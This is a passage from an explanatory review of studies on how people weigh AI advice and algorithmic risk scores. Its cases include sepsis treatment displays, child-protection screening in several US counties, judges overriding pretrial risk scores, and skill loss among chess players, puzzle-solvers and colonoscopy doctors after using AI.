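Marcoccia and colleagues chose a weak model and questions it would fail, so the design partly explains the drop in accuracy. They also checked three stronger models, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. Participants never learned the model's name, and anyone used to better chatbots had some reason to believe its answers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right. That would often be sensible, because a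 person with a reliable source no longer needs to say it.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who took a chatbot's advice gave more detailed answers but did not check its output thoroughly and missed key information. A company could also set up a chatbot to promote a particular choice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the effect.

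### Outputs that do not recommend an answer

An AI can also give people something to think about without arguing for a conclusion. Sivaraman and colleagues studied this with doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Intravenous fluids can raise a patient's blood pressure but may overload the lungs, and guidelines do not settle how much to give. The researchers first observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four real patients from past records, three with an AI display and one without.

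The displays drew on the 100 most similar past patients. Some recommended a treatment, while others showed the patient's risk, what other doctors had done or which features of the case were unusual.

The list of unusual features produced the clearest example of better cue use. For one patient, it included a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids, although a recent scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw the list searched the record for other evidence about her heart. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. The AI would have recommended no fluids, so the doctors who saw the list moved away from its choice. A matching list of typical features had no visible influence on anyone.

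Even mentioning an option could change a decision. For another patient, every display that listed treatment options included diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

Sivaraman and colleagues did not test whether any of these decisions were better. The patient's original doctors had not given diuretics, and nobody can know how he would have fared with them. A mention may remind a doctor of a good option or suggest a poor one. The study also had only five or six doctors per display for each patient, too few to estimate how often each response would occur. It is useful because it shows what doctors did with each piece of information. Measuring only reliance would count a doctor who read about the valve disease, checked the scan and gave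 more fluid as simply disagreeing with the AI.

### Can explanations expose errors?

The usual argument for explanations is that they let people catch an AI's mistakes and see what it left out. If an explanation lets people catch mistakes, those who see it should follow correct advice more often and wrong advice less often.

In the investment game, the explanations failed this test because they made people reject correct predictions about competitive borrowers. AI explanations also did poorly in a trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

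In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who were given a bonus and feedback followed more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. The chatbot gave everyone the same kind of rationale, so the rationale alone was not enough to produce this improvement. But anyone could check the arithmetic in these puzzles, which isn't true of many real decisions. If a chatbot says the ball costs 10 cents, then the bat, which costs $1 more, costs $1.10, and the total is $1.20 instead of the required $1.10. A junior doctor who reads a fluent argument for a diagnosis may have no similar way to check it.

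Results also depend on what an explanation contains. Sivaraman and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other, one favouring explanations based on similar examples and the other favouring explanations based on features. In the first, people saw several examples and whether the AI had been right about each, so they could learn when to trust it. In the second, the example-based explanation was a single similar chest X-ray, while the feature-based one highlighted the part of the image that mattered. An explanation can be a record of the AI's past mistakes or an argument for its latest answer, and there is little reason to expect both to have the same effect.

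The second part of the argument, that explanations reveal what the AI ignored, has a more basic problem, because an AI's explanation comes from the same inputs as its prediction. Gemini could not mention a candidate's personality fit because it never received the rating. A person has to supply that information, and telling people which features an algorithm uses seems to help them. But participants in the hiring experiment already knew what was missing, and they still deferred more to the AI when they could read its reasons.

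Chen and colleagues propose letting users interrupt the AI to ask whether it has considered something they know, or having the AI ask for such facts before it recommends anything. Both would require users to recognise which of their observations the AI lacks and put them into words.

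## Risk scores in child protection and the courts

Child-protection workers often have to combine a risk score with facts it leaves out. When a teacher or neighbour reports possible abuse or neglect, the agency must decide within a day or so whether to send an investigator. The scores several American counties use for this decision draw on past records and ignore the new report, so only the worker has the caller's account. Researchers have studied these decisions in real cases, where they can sometimes see what later happened to the children.

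### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. One member read out the caller's account, others looked up the family's history, and the team had to agree on whether to investigate. They investigated about 30% of reports.

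The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The score was calculated by a regression on several hundred items, and most of its predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. Workers could already look up nearly all of these items. The score would have added nothing for an ideal reasoner who had read every record, so any benefit had to come from saving effort or helping teams use the information they had.

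The researchers randomly assigned households to have a score or not. If a household had one, the team saw it after hearing the caller's account and before deliberating. Workers knew what information the score used, and their managers encouraged but did not require them to consult it. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The trial measured outcomes using hospital records, which is a strength because they do not depend on the agency's own judgement. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17, but this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of admission linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index that combined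 them. All six were lower, although none of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level. The clearest result was that the share of children with extremely high values on the index was about 60% lower, at six in 1,000 compared with 15, but the researchers had not planned to test this. The trial is therefore good but not overwhelming evidence that the score protected children.

### Better decisions without following the score

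The score did not lead teams to investigate more families or to investigate high-scoring children more often. The investigation rate was about the same at every score, with or without the tool. If workers had used naive advice weighting, mixing the score into every decision, the investigation rate would have risen with the score.

Teams chose different children to investigate when they saw the score. Among the children they decided not to investigate, the later harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score, though this difference is also borderline. Because the researchers assigned the score at random, the two groups of families were similar to begin with, so the lower harm suggests that teams had become better at recognising low risk. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found an injured child in about 11% of investigated cases when the team had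 seen it, compared with 6% when the team had not.

The difference was largest among children with the maximum score of 20. Without the tool, the ones teams didn't investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the index was 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference). Teams investigated about as many of these children as before, but they seem to have picked the right ones more often. They must have used something other than the score to choose, since all of these children had the same score.

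The score seems to have affected decisions by changing how teams used other cues. A researcher who had only regressed decisions on the score would have found a weight of about zero in both groups and concluded that the tool made no difference.

One of those cues may have been race, which the score did not use. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. With the tool, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

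Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They could not observe this, so they assumed in the algorithm's favour that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. Even then, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial gives stronger evidence that the score helped the workers than that teams with the score outperform the algorithm alone.

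### What the discussion notes suggest

To find out how the score helped, Grimon and Mills analysed the notes that teams typed as they talked. They trained a language-processing model on notes from about 11,000 reports to sort the text into 131 topics. They then used the topics in each set of notes to predict whether the team had seen a score. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.55, which suggests that the score changed the discussions, but not by much.

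The topics were hard to interpret, so the researchers also counted two groups of words that they thought the score might make more common.

| Words about | Examples | Change in share of notes using them |
|---|---|---|
| Family structure | sibling, older child, custody | +4.1 percentage points (p = 0.059) |
| Time | prior, history, new, now, immediate | +4.3 percentage points (p = 0.039) |

They think the score summarised the family's history, which freed the team to consider the new allegation in light of that history. A worker who sees a high score might ask what has changed since the last investigation, or whether the children now live with the other parent.

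The word counts fit this account but do not establish it. The list of time words mixes terms for the past and the present, so their count would also rise if the score simply made teams talk more about history. The notes don't show how much weight the team gave each fact, and one team member chose what to write down. Discussions did not become significantly shorter, and the researchers did not measure how long teams spent looking up records, so the study has no direct evidence that the score saved this effort.

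The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those with a question mark or the word "unclear" in the notes, or a discussion of at least 15 minutes. This would fit with the score freeing attention for hard problems, but it could also be because the children in these cases came to more harm on average, so there was more harm to prevent. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any score, high or low, might have reminded teams to consider a family's history.

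The evidence that teams chose better is stronger than the evidence about how they did it. The hospital records and the investigators' findings suggest that teams made better use of information outside the score, but the notes allow only a plausible guess about which information they used.

### Two counties with different results

A second trial found that decisions did follow the score more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny, and some received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The score predicts whether a child will have further contact with child protection, according to CSDA (2021), the research centre the county hired to build the tool.

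Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which is encouraging, but new reports are a weaker outcome than hospital admissions because they depend on who sees the child and decides to call. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found no significant change in new reports even though admissions fell. Supervisors could give more weight to predicted risk with or without giving less to their other information, and the Northampton result doesn't show which they did.

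In Douglas County, Colorado, the risk score changed hardly any decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports, some of which came with a score. The teams opened the score only after they had reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached an initial decision.

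When the score matched the workers' own judgment, they said so and moved on. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, which one worker called "useless". When a score differed from their judgment, they usually looked for reasons it was wrong, and many of those reasons were good. One team kept its decision not to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the family's earlier problems. Others noted that the score could not reflect a recent divorce or an injury described in the new report.

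Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the outcome. In one, a score of 16 made a team look again at a child's cuts, which might have come from scratching or abuse. In the other, a score of 20 led a worker to alert the colleagues already handling the family.

Some workers were also mistaken about what data the score used. The tool had no data on parents' criminal records, although the teams did. Yet one worker explained a low score by saying that the family's only history was a drunk-driving charge. Such mistakes can cause cue neglect, because a worker who thinks the score already reflects a parent's conviction has a reason to give the conviction no further weight.

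Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and decisions, and took this as confirmation that the scores seldom changed anyone's mind. That inference is risky, because the Colorado trial found the same lack of association alongside better choices. The transcripts are better evidence, since they record what teams decided before and after they saw the score. However, they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew researchers were recording them.

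### When the software showed the wrong score

A risk score usually agrees with the records it is based on, so it is hard to tell which of the two a worker is following. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault made them disagree. The county introduced a score from 1 to 20 in August 2016 and later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low for some families, though often only slightly.

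In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown on the screen. Decisions moved closer to the score after the county introduced the tool, so workers were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they overrode it appropriately in most of these cases. Displayed scores that were too low did not cause them to miss children at risk.

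They did less well with some of the highest scores. If a child's predicted risk of foster care was 18 or more on the scale, the county required a supervisor's approval to leave the family uninvestigated. In these cases, Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency to follow wrong scores. This may reflect the extra approval step as much as trust in the tool.

A worker could override a wrong score without noticing the error. The caller's account was still correct, as were the family's records, which workers could look up. A worker who considered this evidence would tend to disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones. That is still a good sign for cue use, because it means the score had not displaced the other evidence. A related study, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for the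 errors.

### Why the results differ

The four settings used similar scores in different ways.

| County | When people saw the score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial county, Colorado | After the caller's account, before deliberating | Which children they investigated, but not how often high scorers were among them |
| Douglas, Colorado | After an initial decision | Two decisions |
| Northampton, Pennsylvania | With the case records | More placements and services at the highest predicted risk |
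| Allegheny, Pennsylvania | After a caseworker's recommendation, before the supervisor's decision | Decisions moved closer to the score |

Timing probably explains part of the contrast between the two Colorado counties. Douglas County's teams saw the score after they had compared the allegation with the family's history and reached a decision. By then it was too late for the score to shape their discussion, and they could use it only to confirm or question what they had decided.

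The contrast may also be smaller than it looks. In the larger trial, teams could see the score for more than 2,000 children, and it kept about 20 of them out of the group with extremely high harm. If the benefit came from a few important decisions, a study of 207 reports would be unlikely to include more than one or two of them.

The type of decision matters too. The decision to investigate depends on whether the new allegation meets a legal standard, which the score doesn't measure. The agency also often already knows a family with a high score, so another visit might tell it little. In the Colorado trial, it had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. In Northampton, supervisors were deciding how much attention a case should get, and predicted risk seems more directly relevant to that.

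Rules can also increase reliance on scores without changing anyone's opinion. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) note in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that 29% of children in Allegheny's discretionary cases scored high enough to trigger the approval rule. The rule may account for some of the closer match between scores and decisions there.

These explanations rest on comparisons between counties that differ in many other ways. A comparison within one county might have been more informative. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared morning teams in one county, which could see a score, with afternoon teams, which could not. They report small effects that faded over time, mainly fewer investigations of low-risk families. The design was weak because they did not know which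 cases had gone to morning teams before the tool arrived, so they could not check whether the teams already differed. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool used in the Colorado trial.

### Facts and aims

Many public decisions require people to balance aims as well as use cues to predict outcomes. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial, for example, has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. A risk score can change her view of the facts, such as how likely a new crime is, and it can also change how much importance she gives to preventing one.

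Suppose she thinks that a crime by a released defendant would be four times as bad as jailing someone before trial, whether or not that person would have committed a crime. She should then detain anyone whose probability of committing one, p, satisfies

p × 4 > 1

which means anyone above 25%. She puts one defendant at 20% and would release him. If a score persuades her that the true figure is 30%, she detains him because she has changed her mind about a fact. If she still believes 20%, but a screen full of risk figures makes her treat a crime as six times as bad, her threshold falls to 17% and she detains him because her aims have shifted.

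The decision is the same in both cases, but only the first change can improve accuracy. The second is a change in policy that no legislature or court has chosen. To tell them apart, a researcher needs people's probability estimates as well as their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues collected both from radiologists.

The same information can bear on both a defendant's risk and the harm jail would do him. A job may make him more likely to return to court, and he would lose it in jail. If the risk score already takes employment into account, the judge can safely let the score replace the job as evidence about risk. But the score doesn't measure the harm of losing the job, and she may wrongly overlook that harm if she stops considering the job altogether.

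Child-protection workers also have aims that their risk score does not capture. Cheng and colleagues found that Allegheny's tool predicted its target outcomes better than the workers did, but that the workers were trying to achieve something different. The choice of target is also disputable. The first version of the tool predicted both new reports and foster care. The county later dropped new reports because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect, as *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains. Before that change, a worker who gave the score little weight may have had the right aim, even when the score's prediction was accurate.

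Grimon and Mills suggest a similar explanation for the flat investigation rates in their study. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but workers may have considered how much an investigation would help. A child whose family already has a caseworker could be in great danger and still benefit little from another visit.

### Do scores make people care more about risk?

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether an algorithm's risk assessment shifts people's aims. They had 2,140 members of the public act as officials deciding either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans. They then compared how people's decisions depended on the risk they perceived, with and without the algorithm's assessment.

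In the pretrial task, the assessment made people respond more strongly to differences in perceived risk when deciding whom to detain, which widened the racial gap in detention. In the loan task, it made people more cautious at a given level of risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In both tasks, these shifts counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions. A lender that measured only how well its staff predicted defaults would see an improvement and not notice that they had become less willing to lend.

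The participants were not officials, and their decisions did not affect anyone's freedom or loan. Professionals who have made such decisions for years may have firmer views about how to balance the aims. The Colorado social workers, at least, showed no sign of the same shift, as they did not investigate more families or respond more strongly to predicted risk. The Northampton results could fit either explanation. Supervisors may have learned which children were in most danger, or they may have become more anxious about a danger they already recognised.

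In an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, professional judges read a case and chose a sentence. The researchers varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the case included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one, although it contained the same information about both.

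If judges had merely given more weight to risk, their sentences should have moved in the same direction for both defendants. The assessment may instead have reversed how they weighed poverty, by shifting their attention from blame, where hardship can be a reason for leniency, to future crime, where it can look like a warning sign. The experiment doesn't establish this, since sentences alone cannot show whether judges thought the poor defendant was more dangerous or less deserving of mercy. The sentences were also hypothetical, so the size of the effect may not carry over to court.

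### When judges override a score

Most evidence from real courts comes from comparing decisions before and after a jurisdiction introduced a score, or from comparing judges who handle similar cases. Fogliato and colleagues summarise several studies in which scores rarely led to the large reductions in jailing that policy simulations had suggested were possible, mainly because judges differed so much in how often they followed the recommendations.

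The overrides were not always neutral. In Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions, the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, so two defendants with the same score could leave court with different outcomes.

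In Allegheny County, by contrast, human discretion narrowed the racial gap. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the score alone had determined which children were investigated, the rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. When workers made the decisions, the gap was nine points. Both findings can be true because people who override a score may draw on a caller's account of recent events or on prejudice about who is dangerous.

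Judges also respond unevenly to mistaken advice. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and others of Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained clerical errors. Judges became more lenient when an error made the recommendation for a violent offence too low, but tended to discount the recommendation when an error made it too high. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, caught scores that were too low and were slightly too willing to accept some that were too high. Both groups seem to have resisted errors in one direction more than in the other, and the direction may depend on which mistake they most want to avoid.

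Researchers can't tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm without knowing what the defendant would have done if released, and they can't observe this for defendants the judge detained (the selective labels problem). Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method to address this problem for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

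The researchers found suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. A court that banned overrides would lose the benefit of what these judges know, but allowing all overrides would also keep the larger number that make decisions worse. The average effect of discretion is therefore a poor guide to how well any particular judge uses it.

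## What people learn to notice when they work with AI

Judges who override risk scores well have presumably learned from experience which facts about a defendant matter. A judge who sees a score in every case from the start of her career may learn something different, and that difference would matter most when the score is missing or wrong.

People who decide worse after losing access to an AI may do so for any of three reasons, which discussions of lost skill often treat as one. They may have had less practice at deciding, they may know less about which cues matter, or they may know which cues matter but be less willing to look for them. The evidence is strongest for less practice, more limited for lower motivation, and weakest for worse knowledge of cues, because the main experiments did not measure that knowledge separately.

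### How one cue can block another

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted an electric shock. He then presented the noise together with a light before each shock. When he later tested the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, but rats that had only been exposed to the noise and light together did fear it. The light had preceded the shock equally reliably in both groups, but the first group could already predict the shock from the noise. Kamin called this *blocking*. It is a form of *cue competition*, in which people or animals learn less about a cue because another cue presented with it also predicts the outcome.

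In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains blocking by assuming that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − prediction from all the cues present)

Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray always means disease, which counts as an outcome of 1, and a trainee radiologist has a learning rate of 0.2. Working alone, she doesn't expect disease the first time she sees the shadow, so its strength rises from 0 to 0.2. With more cases, it approaches 1. Now suppose an AI flags every such patient and she already gives the flag a strength of 0.9. She already largely expects disease when she sees the flag, so the shadow's strength rises by only 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02. The flag and the shadow split the remaining 0.1 equally, so the shadow's strength never exceeds 0.05.

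By the same rule, she can still learn about cues that the AI lacks. If the AI doesn't use fever, fever will explain some of its errors, and she can learn from them. An accurate AI should therefore mainly limit her learning about the cues it already uses, which does no harm until she has to work without the AI.

This account assumes that she finds out the right answer, but radiologists and judges often don't. People can also reason about cues, and a trainee who wants to learn may study the shadow regardless of what the AI has flagged. Even in animals, blocking does not occur reliably. Maes and colleagues reported in 2016 that they failed to produce it in 15 experiments with rodents.

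Researchers could test directly whether AI causes blocking by training two groups on the same cases, one with an accurate AI and one without, and telling both groups the outcomes. They would then remove the AI and use policy capturing to see which cues each group had learned. Bauer and colleagues' investment game was fairly similar to this test, and it found that predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on cue weights. This is only weak evidence against blocking, because the participants already had views about which borrowers to trust and were not learning the cues from scratch.

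### Puzzles with part of the answer filled in

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 participants, all with university degrees, put six objects in order using a list of logical clues. Some objects also had a mark that hinted at their position. For example, an object with a horizontal line was more likely to belong in fourth place. Participants saw the correct order after every puzzle, so they could learn what the marks meant.

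Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then under one of three conditions for 20 minutes, then alone again for about eight minutes. In the middle stage, 42 people had no AI. The others could ask a simulated AI for help once per puzzle, and lost a small number of points if they did. The AI was always right. It revealed the position of one randomly chosen object to 47 people and of three objects to 43.

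In the final stage, people who had used the one-position AI placed fewer objects correctly per minute than people who had never had an AI, though the difference is borderline (p = 0.08). People who had used the three-position AI did about as well as those who had never had one. Cue competition would predict the opposite, since people should learn less from the marks when an AI reveals more of the answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes it only repeated information that the clues already gave.

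The scores combine skill at deduction with knowledge of the marks, so they can't show which one suffered. The researchers could have separated the two by removing the marks from some of the final puzzles and checking how much each group slowed down.

People who asked the AI for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later did clearly worse than people who started out equally good and never asked. They placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. People who asked less often did about as well as equally skilled people who never asked. However, participants chose how often to ask. Someone who was tired or stuck would have asked more often and might have done worse later even if the AI had no effect.

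Wu and colleagues also conclude that the three-position AI widened the gap between strong and weak participants. In the final stage, those who had started in the top half placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, and those who had started in the bottom half placed 2.63. Without AI, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. But they tested the gap only within each condition, not whether it differed between conditions, and each half contained only about 20 people.

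### Naming the best move or only flagging the position

People might keep more of their skill when an AI points out where to look than when it gives them the answer, because they still have to work out the answer themselves. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments in some games, the software showed the best move. In other games it signalled only that the position was important, and in others it gave no help.

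Showing players the best move improved that move the most, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. When players were only warned that a position mattered, they thought more carefully, improved the immediate move by less and also played better afterwards. Overall, both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move from the warning alone, while weaker players got less. Such a warning is probably of little use to someone who doesn't know which features of the position to examine.

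The researchers attribute the later mistakes partly to reduced effort. Another possible reason is that a player who copies a strong move may not understand the plan behind it, and then has to play on from a position she would not have chosen. The experiment measured later moves in the same games, so it doesn't show whether either kind of help had a lasting effect on skill.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a longer study by three of the same researchers. More than 200 students in chess clubs trained with an AI tutor for three months. All received automatic tips at strategic moments, and some, chosen at random, could also ask for help at any time, including the best next move. The students who received only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for help improved by 30%. The gap remained weeks after the training ended.

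Students used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. They had therefore worked out far fewer moves for themselves, so the most obvious explanation for the gap is that they practiced less. Strong players also asked too often, and students said in interviews that they knew asking too often would hurt their learning. Both groups had AI tips, so the study shows that unlimited help was worse than limited help, but not whether AI help is worse than none.

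Those who could ask for help also reported being less engaged, so lower motivation may have contributed. The results don't show whether they had learned less about which features of a position matter or had only become slower at working out moves.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for a loss of motivation by recording how often people gave up. In three experiments, online participants worked through a series of problems, some with the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The table shows the results for those three problems.

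| | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers, so the group without AI lost more of its weak participants. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. People who had used the AI still solved fewer problems, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.24).

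Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But people also skip problems they don't know how to solve, and those with the AI had practised fractions less. The reading experiment is more persuasive evidence of reduced motivation, because five practice questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading comprehension. The extra skipping there (p = 0.008) more probably reflects reluctance to try. That reluctance may have been a brief reaction to losing a convenient tool, since the test came immediately after the AI was removed.

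How people used the chatbot may also matter. In the second experiment, those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

### Doctors on days without AI

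Online participants have little at stake, and experienced professionals may hold on to their skills better. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the video of the bowel. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

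In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, that share fell to 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have only changed their habits. The review *Augmentation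 or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible cause.

The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the rate before the AI arrived, although this smaller fall was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because their comparison groups contain doctors who have become worse at working without it. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection on all days and produced the same pattern. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss may have mainly affected less dangerous growths.

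Even if the AI caused the fall, the study can't show how. The researchers had no data on how long doctors inspected the bowel, so the doctors may have searched less or failed to recognise growths they would once have noticed. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the AI's marks might focus less on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. The study did not measure this either. In their reply to such letters, the Polish researchers describe their work as a way to generate hypotheses.

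*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors stop using AI completely. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used one and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
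|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement at the end largely disappears when the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each examination. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

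The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, and they may have formed a habit of waiting for its marks. That habit might have faded once they stopped using it. But the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, they are statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors might have been expected to improve between the first and last phases, which were an average of 17 months apart. Without a comparison group that never used AI, the trial can't show whether they learned less than they would have without it.

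### Teaching people to use a better cue

An AI could also add to people's skills by directing them to cues they don't yet know how to use. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models an algorithm that chooses which cues a person sees but doesn't give an answer. For example, it might choose which tests a doctor orders and leave her to interpret the results.

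Let *a* be the true weight of a test and *h* the weight she gives it. If the tests are independent and in standard units, and she is right about the average patient, her expected squared error is

sum of (a − h)² for the tests she sees + sum of a² for the tests she doesn't see

A test therefore helps her only if the weight she gives it has the right sign and is less than twice the true weight. The table shows the paper's example.

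| | True weight | Doctor's weight | Change in error if she sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.16 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.0075 |

Test 1 is the most informative, but she overreacts to it so much that she does better without it. For a single patient, the algorithm should recommend only tests 2 and 3, which gives her an error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if she used all three tests.

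If the algorithm always recommends tests 2 and 3, however, she never learns to use test 1. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. With all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every later patient. With tests 2 and 3 alone, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one. After three patients, the total error is lower with all three tests (0.2525 compared with 0.2725). If the algorithm's designer counts each patient less than the one before, teaching her test 1 is still worthwhile as long as each patient counts more than 64% as much as the previous one.

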